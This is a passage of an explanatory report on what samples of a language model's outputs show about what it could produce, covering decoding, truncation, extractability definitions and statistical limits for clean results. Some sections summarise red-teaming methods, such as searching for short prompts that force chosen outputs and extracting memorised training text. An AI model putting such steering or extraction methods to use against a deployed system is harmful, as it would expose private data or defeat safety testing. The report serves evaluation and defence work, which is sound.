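# Extrapolating from Samples of a Language Model's Outputs to What It Could Produce

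## What is the difference between observed, produced and producible outputs?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user types a question and the program writes an answer, often a different one each time the user asks. Companies, governments and academic researchers test these programs before and after release. An evaluator sends the model some questions, reads the answers, and concludes, for example, that it writes working code or that it never gives dangerous advice. The conclusion nearly always covers more answers than the evaluator has read. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do. The answers a model can give include some that nobody has seen and that it may never give.

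An *observed output* is one that an evaluator has recorded and examined. A *produced output* is one that the model has emitted or will emit, whether or not anyone examines it. A *producible output* is one that the model could emit under stated prompts and settings, within a stated number of attempts.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for household advice. Before release, its testers ask the chatbot 1,000 times what to mix to clean a mouldy bathroom. They read every answer, and none recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a poisonous gas. After release, the chatbot answers the same question a billion times over the years. (Real users would ask many different questions, which matters later in the report.) The testers want to use their 1,000 observed outputs to draw conclusions about the billion produced ones. They might also want to conclude that the chatbot could not give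 the dangerous answer at all.

### From a prompt to an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, it assigns probabilities to *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the 12 German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers are split into 27 tokens. The text a user supplies is the *prompt*.

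Their example is the text "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for teaching purposes, the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To write, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and picks again. If it picked "all", then "the" has a probability of .77 and "your" .17 at the next step. The program repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

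The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. The continuation "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34, and "all your" has .44 × .17, or about .075. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, state the rule in general. For a prompt $x$ and an output made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, it amounts to

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

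where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

The program picks each token by a rule called the *decoding* method. Under *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt should return the same text every time. Under *sampling*, it picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and most services use sampling.

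A setting called *temperature* changes how heavily the die is loaded. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* works this through for the four words above, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are the ones already given. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59 and that of "that" falls to .02. At 0.1 "all" stands at .95 and "the" at .05, and the chapter prints 0 for the other two words.

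Those zeros come from rounding. Applying the formula to the scores gives "that" a probability of about 4 in 100 million. A tester who drew the next word 1,000 times would almost certainly never see "that", but a service that made a billion draws would produce it about 39 times.

The prompt, the model and the decoding settings together determine an *output distribution*, which is the probability of each possible output for that prompt. Evaluators rarely care about one exact wording. The testers of the chatbot, for example, want to know about any answer that recommends the poisonous mixture, however it is phrased. Nazeri and colleagues therefore use a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, to mark each output as harmful or harmless. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt is then like tossing the same biased coin. The *elicitation probability* is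 the probability that one sampled output to a given prompt shows a specified behaviour.

The coin comparison depends on the samples being independent, meaning that one draw doesn't change the odds of the next. This holds when every request starts afresh from the same prompt, but not within a single conversation, because the chatbot's earlier answers become part of the text it continues.

Keeping the settings the same also matters a good deal. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures. They found no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

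Suppose the chatbot's elicitation probability for the dangerous advice is one in ten million, though nobody at the company knows this. The chance that any of the 1,000 test answers contains the advice is about one in 10,000. About 100 of the billion answers people get in use would contain it, even though the testers' observation is accurate.

### Quine's four classes

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In "The Problem of Meaning in Linguistics", an essay in *From a Logical Point of View* (1953), the philosopher W. V. Quine asks what a grammarian working on a previously unstudied language is trying to describe. The grammarian wants rules that yield all the sequences of sounds that belong to the language and no others, which raises the question of what makes a sequence belong.

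Quine thinks a grammar should cover sentences that no one has happened to say, as well as those that speakers utter. He sets out four classes of sequences, each larger than the one before, and excludes non-speech noises and scraps of foreign dialects from all of them. H contains the sequences observed so far. I adds those that professionals will observe in the future. J contains every sequence that ever occurs, past or future, observed or not. K, the class the grammarian aims to describe, contains every sequence that speakers *could* utter without striking other speakers as bizarre.

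The classes carry over to an evaluation fairly directly.

| Class | Quine's grammarian | An evaluator | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Sequences observed so far | Transcripts examined so far | The 1,000 test answers |
| I | All sequences that professionals ever observe | All transcripts that anyone ever examines | The 1,000, plus any answers that staff read later, for instance after complaints |
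| J | All sequences that ever occur | Everything the model ever emits | The test answers and the billion answers in use |
| K | All sequences that speakers could utter without seeming bizarre | Everything the model could emit under stated conditions | Every answer the chatbot could give, including those it never gives |

H and I are classes of observed outputs, J is the class of produced outputs, and K corresponds to the producible outputs. A company might log all billion answers, but a log that nobody has examined adds nothing to H.

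Quine thinks the first three classes are reasonably well defined. H is a finished record and I is a growing one. J goes beyond any record, but there is still a plain fact about what belongs to it. His trouble is with K, of which he writes, "The joker here is 'could'; we cannot substitute 'will'." There is no upper limit on the length of a sentence, so K is infinite, but speakers will have uttered only finitely many sentences by the time the language dies out or changes into another. Replacing "could" with "will" would therefore reduce K to J and exclude from the language every good sentence that no one ever says.

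The point about "will" still applies to language models, although outputs of capped length come from a finite (if immense) set of possibilities. If the company had closed the chatbot after one week, J would be far smaller and might not include the dangerous answer, but the program would be the same. The number of people who use a model, what they ask and when the company switches it off affect what it *will* emit, but not what it *could* emit under given conditions. An evaluator who wants to describe the model, rather than the history of its use, is therefore trying to learn about K.

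Quine explains what "could" commits the grammarian to by going back through the classes. The proposed K must include everything in H and exclude any sequence that speakers have in fact found bizarre. The grammarian also predicts that later observations, the rest of I, will fit K, and hypothesizes that the unobserved utterances in J fit too. Quine sees nothing further to check, and he suspects that the extra force of "could" is a relic of myth preserved in the grammar of European languages. This suspicion is typical of Quine, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, denied a place in serious science to terms, including "necessity", that other philosophers used without explanation. He still keeps "could", and in the end explains it through the simplicity of the laws that people use to extrapolate from what does occur.

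The linguist Noam Chomsky quoted that explanation with approval in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He too insisted that the grammatical sentences of a language are not the same as any collection gathered in the field, since the collection is finite and depends partly on who happened to be talking.

### Where the comparison fails

Quine's K includes only what speakers would accept, but a model's possible outputs have no comparable limit. Chomsky's best-known example pairs "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words backwards, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any English speaker can hear that only the first is grammatical, and a grammarian excludes the second. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary could emit either. According to *Large Language Models*, this is the drawback of plain random sampling, because although each odd token is improbable,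 there are so many that they are chosen often enough to produce weird sentences.

Linguists may also discard some of what people say. Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, and pointed out that recordings of natural speech contain many false starts and broken rules. A linguist describing English can leave out slips of the tongue because they aren't part of the language. An evaluator of the chatbot can't discard slips in the same way, because a user who gets a recommendation of bleach and ammonia has received it even if it came from a very unlikely sample.

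Probability also plays a different part in the two cases. Chomsky warned his colleagues against reading "possible" as "highly probable", and against the idea that a linguist simply rounds very low probabilities down to impossible. His two nonsense sentences had presumably never occurred in English conversation, so a linguist could not tell them apart by frequency. Whether a language model could emit a text under fixed conditions, however, does depend on the text's probability. Rounding down is still a mistake, because a very unlikely text can appear if the model is sampled enough times. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the word "that" looked like zero, but the word would turn up dozens of times in a billion draws.

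Quine's classes also list each sequence only once, but an evaluator needs to count how often each one occurs. Under greedy decoding, 1,000 runs on one prompt should give the same text 1,000 times, so H should have a single member. However, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, reports that commercial services return varying answers even at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. According to msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a model called Qwen3-235B and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for 102 tokens and then diverged. H would then have 80 members, but it would not show whether a given output occurred 900 times or 12.

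A language has more or less one K, but a model has a different set of producible outputs for every prompt and configuration. Quine met a small version of this problem. An English speaker can say of any gibberish that it is not English, and the gibberish then occurs inside a normal English sentence. Unless the grammarian excludes quotation, K includes every pronounceable noise. A user can similarly ask the chatbot to repeat a sentence about bleach and ammonia. If "could" means "could under some prompt or other", the chatbot could produce almost any text, and the claim is of little interest.

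A useful claim therefore has to specify its conditions. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to record the exact version of the system, any further training, the means of access, the temperature, any tools, and the limits on tokens or queries. The conditions also include the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the operators of most chatbots put ahead of whatever the user types. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words. If the company rewrites its chatbot's system prompt after the test, the billion answers come from a different output distribution from the one the testers sampled. J may then fall outside the K they had in mind, whereas Quine's J lies inside his K if the grammar is right.

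Outside evaluators can't always choose the conditions under which they sample a model. For example, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, setting the temperature has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

One last difference favours the evaluator. A villager who hears the same question 1,000 times will remember hearing it before. A model's *weights*, the numbers that are fixed by training and determine its probabilities, are stored in a file. Whoever holds the file can copy it, run every copy from the same starting point, and collect as many independent samples as they can pay for. They can also calculate probabilities directly. For example, they can calculate the probability of "all your" after "So long and thanks for" as .44 × .17, without waiting for the model to write those words. Quine had no such method for speakers, but the holder of the weights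 can give "could" a definite meaning for a single specified text under specified conditions by calculating the text's probability.

The calculation works for only one text at a time, but "recommends mixing bleach with ammonia" describes an enormous number of texts. Nazeri and colleagues explain that one could in principle lay out every possible output as a branching tree, judge each one, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, but the tree is far too large for any computer. The calculation also doesn't identify which prompts an evaluator should try. And people who reach a model only through a company's service usually don't have the weights.

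Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the same output, as the 80 outputs show. Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), explains that a server processes requests in batches, and that the batch size changes with the number of people using the service and very slightly affects the arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also change a model's responses, since a tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the text. So a copy of the weights on other hardware is close to the deployed system but not identical to it. This may matter little for rates measured over many samples, but it invalidates a claim that a certain prompt always returns a certain text.

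### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the company now publishes its test result as "The chatbot does not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia." A reader could interpret this in at least three ways, and the 1,000 transcripts support them to very different degrees.

The sentence may be about what has *occurred*. One transcript is enough to establish that an output occurred, provided the record is accurate and comes from the system in question. Establishing that an output has not occurred is harder. Careful reading is enough to check "None of the 1,000 test answers recommended it", but checking "The chatbot has never recommended it" directly would require searching every answer the chatbot has given to date.

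Or the sentence may be about a *rate*, such as that the chatbot recommends the mixture in fewer than one answer in a million. The evidence for this is a count of recommendations in a test, plus a reason to think that the test samples resemble the answers given in use. Independent samples at the right settings justify that assumption for one prompt, but not for a public that words the question in thousands of ways or asks about drains instead of bathrooms. A rate also doesn't determine the exact number of recommendations. If the elicitation probability is one in ten million, a billion answers will contain about 100 recommendations, but the actual number might well be 93 or 108.

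Finally, the company may mean that the chatbot *could not* recommend the mixture. This claim is stronger than the other two readings because it also rules out answers that the chatbot never has occasion to give. No number of harmless answers can establish it without a further assumption or some knowledge of how the system works. A single recommendation refutes it for the conditions under which the recommendation appeared, but a reader who knows only that the chatbot could recommend the mixture knows almost nothing about how often it does.

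This is why the definition of a producible output mentions the number of attempts. If each answer has a one-in-ten-million chance of containing the recommendation, a user who asks ten times has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting it, and most people would say the chatbot won't give it to them. With the same model, prompt and temperature, the company that answers a billion times should expect to give it about 100 times.

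## Which outputs can a language model produce at all?

Suppose the company behind the household chatbot wants to publish the strongest version of its claim, that the chatbot *could not* recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. If the chatbot samples from its whole vocabulary, we know without testing that this claim is false.

The *softmax* function turns raw scores into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to a power that depends on each token's score, and $e$ raised to any finite power is greater than zero. Every token therefore has some probability at every step, however low its score. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. The *support* of an output distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, the support for any prompt, even a question about the capital of Peru, contains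 every string of tokens up to the length limit, including the dangerous advice, the same advice in Welsh, and the word "mop" repeated until the limit.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5000}$ strings of exactly 1,000 tokens. A much safer chatbot with the same vocabulary could produce any of them, and so could an untrained copy of the model.

### A library of every book

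Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book written with 25 characters in his story "The Library of Babel". Inframethodology's *The Artifice of Babel*, a blog post that draws on Quine's book *Quiddities*, puts its size at $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ volumes. Quine grants that the library contains the complete truth about everything, so far as words can express it, but a reader has no way of knowing which volume to pick up.

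He also thinks the size of the volumes is arbitrary, because some other volume always continues the text. The librarians could therefore translate everything into Morse code and keep only short pieces, for example the 131,072 possible strips of 17 dots and dashes. Quine ends with a library of two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash, from which a reader can spell out everything in Borges's library.

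Under plain sampling, the support of a model's output distribution (the set of texts with nonzero probability) depends only on the list of tokens and the length limit. An evaluator who reports that a text is in the support has therefore shown only that it can be written with those tokens within that limit.

The probabilities distinguish one model from another. If each token in a specified 100-token text has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the whole text has a probability of $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Someone who drew a billion answers every second would wait about 40 trillion years for it on average, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

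However, a text can be very improbable without being strange. If two tokens each have a probability very close to 0.5 at every step, then $2^{100}$ texts, about $10^{30}$, are each as improbable as the one above, and nearly every answer is one of them. Yet they make up only about one in $10^{470}$ of all strings of 100 tokens.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprise per token in a long output almost certainly comes close to the average *entropy*. A token's surprise is $-\log_2$ of its probability, in bits, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit. Entropy is the surprise expected from the model's probabilities at each step. Long outputs therefore almost always belong to a "typical set", a vanishingly small share of all grammatical strings.

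A dangerous answer can easily lie inside the typical set, so the company can't rule out such answers by reading "could not" as "lies outside the typical set". Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one token with a probability of one in ten million and is otherwise ordinary. That token adds about 23 bits of surprisal, or 0.023 bits per token, which hardly changes the average.

### Decoding settings that remove outputs

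Some outputs fall outside the support if the program samples from only part of the vocabulary. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines *top-k* sampling as setting the probabilities of all but the $k$ most probable tokens to zero and scaling up the rest. With $k = 2$, the prompt "So long and thanks for" can continue only with "all", now at .57, or "the", now at .43. The words "your" and "that" have a probability of exactly zero.

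*Top-p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of .9, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to .92, and drops "that". Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to .95, which is enough to pass the threshold alone. The program then drops the other three tokens, so "that" never appears, no matter how many samples are drawn.

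Truncation therefore makes it possible to prove that a model can't produce certain texts. Anyone with the weights can check a specific text token by token, and if truncation excludes any token at its position, the model can't produce that text from that prompt. Proving that the chatbot can't recommend bleach and ammonia is much harder, because every possible wording of the advice would have to contain an excluded token. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ cuts the number of possible 1,000-token outputs from $10^{5000}$ to about $10^{1602}$, so many wordings of the advice could remain. Nazeri and colleagues note that even in models trained to avoid harmful responses, the probability of one is rarely exactly zero.

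Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with $k = 1$. With it, a model can produce only one output for a fixed prompt, unless rounding differences between runs change the result.

Rounding also removes a few outputs. In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so a token's probability becomes exactly zero if its score, after division by the temperature, is more than about 104 below the highest one. The scores of "all" and "that" differ by 1.7, so rounding would remove "that" only at temperatures below about 0.016. Rounding is a poor basis for a safety claim because it depends on the number format and the software rather than on anything the company chose.

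### Tokens that can never rank first

Under greedy decoding a token appears only if it has the highest score, and for some tokens that may be impossible after any text at all. The reason is geometric. Just before the output, a model represents the text so far as a list of $d$ numbers, $x$. Each token $i$ has a list of the same length, $w_i$, and its score is the product $w_i \cdot x$ (some models also add a constant). Suppose that the list for token 4 happens to be a weighted average of the lists for tokens 1, 2 and 3, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

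$$w_4 \cdot x = \lambda_1 (w_1 \cdot x) + \lambda_2 (w_2 \cdot x) + \lambda_3 (w_3 \cdot x) \le \max(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x,\; w_3 \cdot x)$$

because an average can't be larger than the largest thing in it. If $d$ is 2, one can draw the first three tokens as the corners of a triangle and token 4 as a point inside. Whichever direction $x$ points in, one of the corners lies further along it.

Demeter and colleagues identified this weakness in language models in 2020 and found evidence of it in small ones, according to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022). Larger models could in theory have it too, since a translation model may have 30,000 tokens and a $d$ of only about 1,000. Grivas and colleagues wrote a program that, for each token, either finds an $x$ that puts the token first or proves that none exists.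 None of the seven language models they tested, which included GPT-2, had a token that could never rank first. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, but nearly all were single characters or garbled fragments, and the researchers expected no noticeable effect on translations.

Even if the chatbot had such a token, the company could not rely on it, because the token still has a positive probability under sampling. That probability is never more than a half, since some other token always scores at least as high. The model can also usually spell the same word with different tokens. A token that passes the test may still not rank first for any prompt, because Grivas and colleagues let $x$ be any list of numbers between −100 and 100, whether or not any actual text produces it.

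### When the user can choose the prompt

If a chatbot complies with a request to repeat a dangerous sentence, it will produce that sentence even under greedy decoding. Quine saw two ways to stop quotation from making every noise count as English. The grammarian can stop counting sentences that use quotation as normal speech, or can stop counting a noise inside a quotation as having occurred. Both require a way to recognise the spoken equivalent of quotation marks that is general enough for any language.

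An evaluator can similarly exclude prompts that contain the answer, or ignore outputs that the model copied from the prompt. But a prompt can supply the answer without containing it word for word. The user could write the sentence in French, or backwards, or in two halves for the chatbot to join. They could describe the mixture at length and ask for a one-line summary. At some point in this series the chatbot starts to contribute something of its own, and I doubt there is a general rule for identifying that point.

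When the prompt can be anything, the range of possible outputs is as wide as it could be. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used a very simple computer that reads the first symbols of a string, looks up a rule for them, adds the result to the end of the string and deletes symbols from the front. With 1,857 rules, this machine can carry out any algorithm. They searched for and found a system prompt that makes Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct apply every rule correctly at a temperature of zero. With an outer loop that keeps feeding the string back in, the model can then run any program written into the string.

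They got the same result from networks with random weights, after training a separate code that translates the machine's symbols into inputs and outputs for the network. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't extend what it can compute. If even a network that has learned nothing could produce a given output under some prompt and encoding, then that kind of possibility can't be what people want to know about when they evaluate a chatbot.

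### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied which outputs a model can be made to produce when the prompt is limited in length. They treated this as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system into a desired state. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make the model produce a chosen next token under greedy decoding. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the article, they succeeded at least 97% of the time with Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The success rate for Falcon-7b was only 46% when they drew the token from its whole vocabulary, without favouring likely tokens.

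Adding four tokens or fewer to the prompt made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a token's low probability under one prompt is weak evidence about its probability under others. The failures are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. The models were also small by today's standards, and the experiments covered only a single token of output.

Counting the possible prompts puts a firm limit on how many long outputs a model can produce. There are about $10^{500}$ prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Greedy decoding returns one output for each, so these prompts can produce at most one in $10^{4500}$ of the possible 1,000-token strings. But we can't tell from this count which strings are out of reach, and the dangerous advice could well be among the reachable ones.

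A later theoretical result seems to point the other way. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost always *surjective*, meaning that some input leads to any given output. A typical building block turns an input $x$ into $f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN rescales its input to a limited size and $f$ is continuous. To get the output $y$, one needs an $x$ for which

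$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side is bounded for all $x$ because LN bounds the input to $f$. It therefore maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required $x$. Chaining blocks extends the result to a whole transformer.

Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by getting GPT-2, a model from 2019, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. But their inputs are arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a user can enter only tokens, each of which corresponds to a fixed list. They also read the whole sentence off the last layer at once instead of letting the model write it token by token. They acknowledge that the theorems don't apply directly to ordinary prompts, so there is no conflict with the counting limit. The theorems also don't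 provide a practical way to find the input. Surjectivity is not a sign of capability either, because, as they point out, a function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective.

### Putting numbers on "could"

A usable definition of a producible output has to fix the prompts, the decoding settings, the number of attempts $n$ and a probability $p$. Hayes and colleagues developed such a definition for *memorisation*, in which a model reproduces passages of its training text. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether greedy decoding returns the rest word for word.

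They show how this test can mislead with a passage from the training text of a model called Pythia 12B. Given the first 50 tokens, greedy decoding got the next 36 right. The correct token then ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and its output never returned to the true passage. If it had chosen the correct token, every later token of the passage would have ranked first. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and a temperature of 1, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 remaining tokens correctly, which was higher than the probability of the text that greedy decoding chose.

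Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how likely the passage is to appear at least once in $n$ independent attempts. If $q$ is its probability in one attempt, it fails to appear in all $n$ with probability $(1-q)^n$. The passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

At $q = 0.162$, four attempts give a better than even chance of seeing the passage, and 27 give a 99% chance. The researchers checked the formula by drawing 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched it.

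The same definition works for any output or kind of output, with $q$ as the elicitation probability. The table applies it to the memorised passage and two earlier examples.

| Output | $q$ | Attempts for $p = 0.5$ | Attempts for $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | 0.162 | 4 | 27 |
| Dangerous advice | $10^{-7}$ | About 6.9 million | About 46 million |
| Specified 100-token text at 0.5 per token | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | About $9 \times 10^{29}$ | About $6 \times 10^{30}$ |

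All three outputs have a nonzero probability under plain sampling, but the differences between them in the table match what people mean by "could". A user could extract the passage in an afternoon, the dangerous advice takes millions of attempts, and nobody will ever see the last text.

The definition includes the decoding settings because they change $q$. So *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a framework for privacy audits, states the definition for a fixed decoding scheme. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that fill in tokens in an order other than left to right, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens at the steps where the model recovers them.

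Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no specific values for $n$ and $p$, since a company may not mind if a stock phrase comes out in a few attempts but should mind if someone's phone number does. They suggest setting $n$ above the number of queries an attacker can make. A company can also keep attackers below $n$ by limiting how often people query the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also lets the evaluator decide how high a probability counts as success.

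If the definition allows several prompts, the evaluator must also decide whose attempts to count. Suppose people ask the cleaning question in 10,000 equally common wordings, and the dangerous advice has a probability of one in 1,000 under one wording and zero under the others. The average over all requests is still one in ten million, but someone who keeps using the bad wording has an even chance of getting the advice within 693 attempts, rather than the 6.9 million that the average would imply. The average is the right figure for predicting how often the advice will appear in ordinary use. For a determined user, the evaluator needs the highest $q$ among the allowed prompts, and must choose a reasonable rule for excluding prompts that supply the answer.

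An evaluator with the weights can calculate $q$ for a specified text and so determine whether the text is producible in this sense. For a kind of output, such as the dangerous advice, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this sum can't exceed the true $q$, however incomplete the search. A large enough sum therefore proves that the advice is producible at a given $n$ and $p$, but a small sum doesn't prove that it isn't, because the answers the search missed may have any amount of the remaining probability.

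## What does it show when an output never appears in a sample?

Adding up the probabilities of known harmful answers gives a lower limit on how often the chatbot recommends bleach and ammonia. A sample gives an upper limit, even if the advice never appears in it. The company's 1,000 harmless answers about the mouldy bathroom are a *clean result*, an evaluation in which the behaviour being tested for never appeared.

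If each answer independently contains the advice with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ answers are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless answers in a row would be a fluke of about one in 23,000, so the company can dismiss that rate. At one in 10,000, the same result would occur 90% of the time, so it is hardly evidence against that rate at all. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate for which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

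$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*.

With 1,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.3%, or 3 million dangerous answers in a billion. With 10,000, it is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 in a billion. The company would need 30 million clean answers to bring the limit down to one in ten million, the true rate assumed earlier.

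The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance also applies it to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the actual rate.

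### The exact interval

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to samples that contain some harmful answers. If $x$ of the $n$ answers are harmful, its upper end $\overline{p}$ and lower end $\underline{p}$ solve

$$\Pr(X \le x \mid \overline{p}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr(X \ge x \mid \underline{p}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

where $X$ is the number of harmful answers in a sample of $n$ at the given rate, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At a rate $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ harmful answers is $\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$. At the upper end, a count as low as the one observed would have a probability of only $\alpha/2$. At the lower end, the same is true of a count as high as the one observed.

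When $x$ is zero, the first probability is $(1-\overline{p})^n$, and the lower end is zero. The upper end is about $3.7/n$ rather than $3/n$, because this version reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. Nazeri and colleagues use 99% confidence, which raises the upper end to about $5.3/n$. They also note that the interval doesn't narrow steadily as the sample grows, because it jumps whenever a harmful output appears. One dangerous answer in 10,000 would move the company's one-sided limit from 0.03% to 0.047%.

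Clean results need this exact method because the usual one doesn't work for them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting an average score with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. For yes-or-no scores, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average. That works well for a model that gets 65% of its maths questions right. For a clean result, $\bar{s}$ is zero, so the margin is also zero, as if the company had proved that the advice never appears.

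### 10,000 answers from 100 prompts

The rule of three treats every answer as an independent draw. Repeated answers to one prompt are independent if the claim is only about that prompt, but the company wants to make a claim about everyone who asks how to clean a bathroom. Suppose its testers write 100 wordings of the question and sample each 100 times. If a wording is bad, many of its 100 answers will be bad, so those answers give partly the same information.

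Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two answers to the same prompt. With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 50.5. The *effective sample size* is 10,000 divided by 50.5, or about 198, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

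That figure is only rough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. (The paper is a preprint, and Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security firm.) Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own rate and the rates follow a beta distribution. For the company's test, with $\rho$ still at 0.5, this model gives a limit of about 0.58%.

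The company could also assume nothing about how the rate varies between wordings. In the worst case, some wordings always produce the advice and the rest never do. The company would then learn no more from a hundred answers to one wording than from a single answer, and the limit would be 3%.

Which of these figures applies depends on $\rho$. The company can't estimate $\rho$ from a sample in which every verdict is "harmless", because measuring a correlation requires verdicts that vary. It would have to estimate $\rho$ from a model that fails more often, or assume a high value to be safe.

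Miller could measure the effect directly on ordinary tests, where models get some questions wrong. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test the factor was only 1.10, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every test. Miller also shows that taking more answers to the same questions soon stops helping. In his worked example, it can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The company would therefore learn more by asking 10,000 different wordings once each.

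Evaluators also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

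### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. On one, the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate $p$. On the other, the rate is acceptable, at $rp$, where $r$ is a fraction such as a half. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

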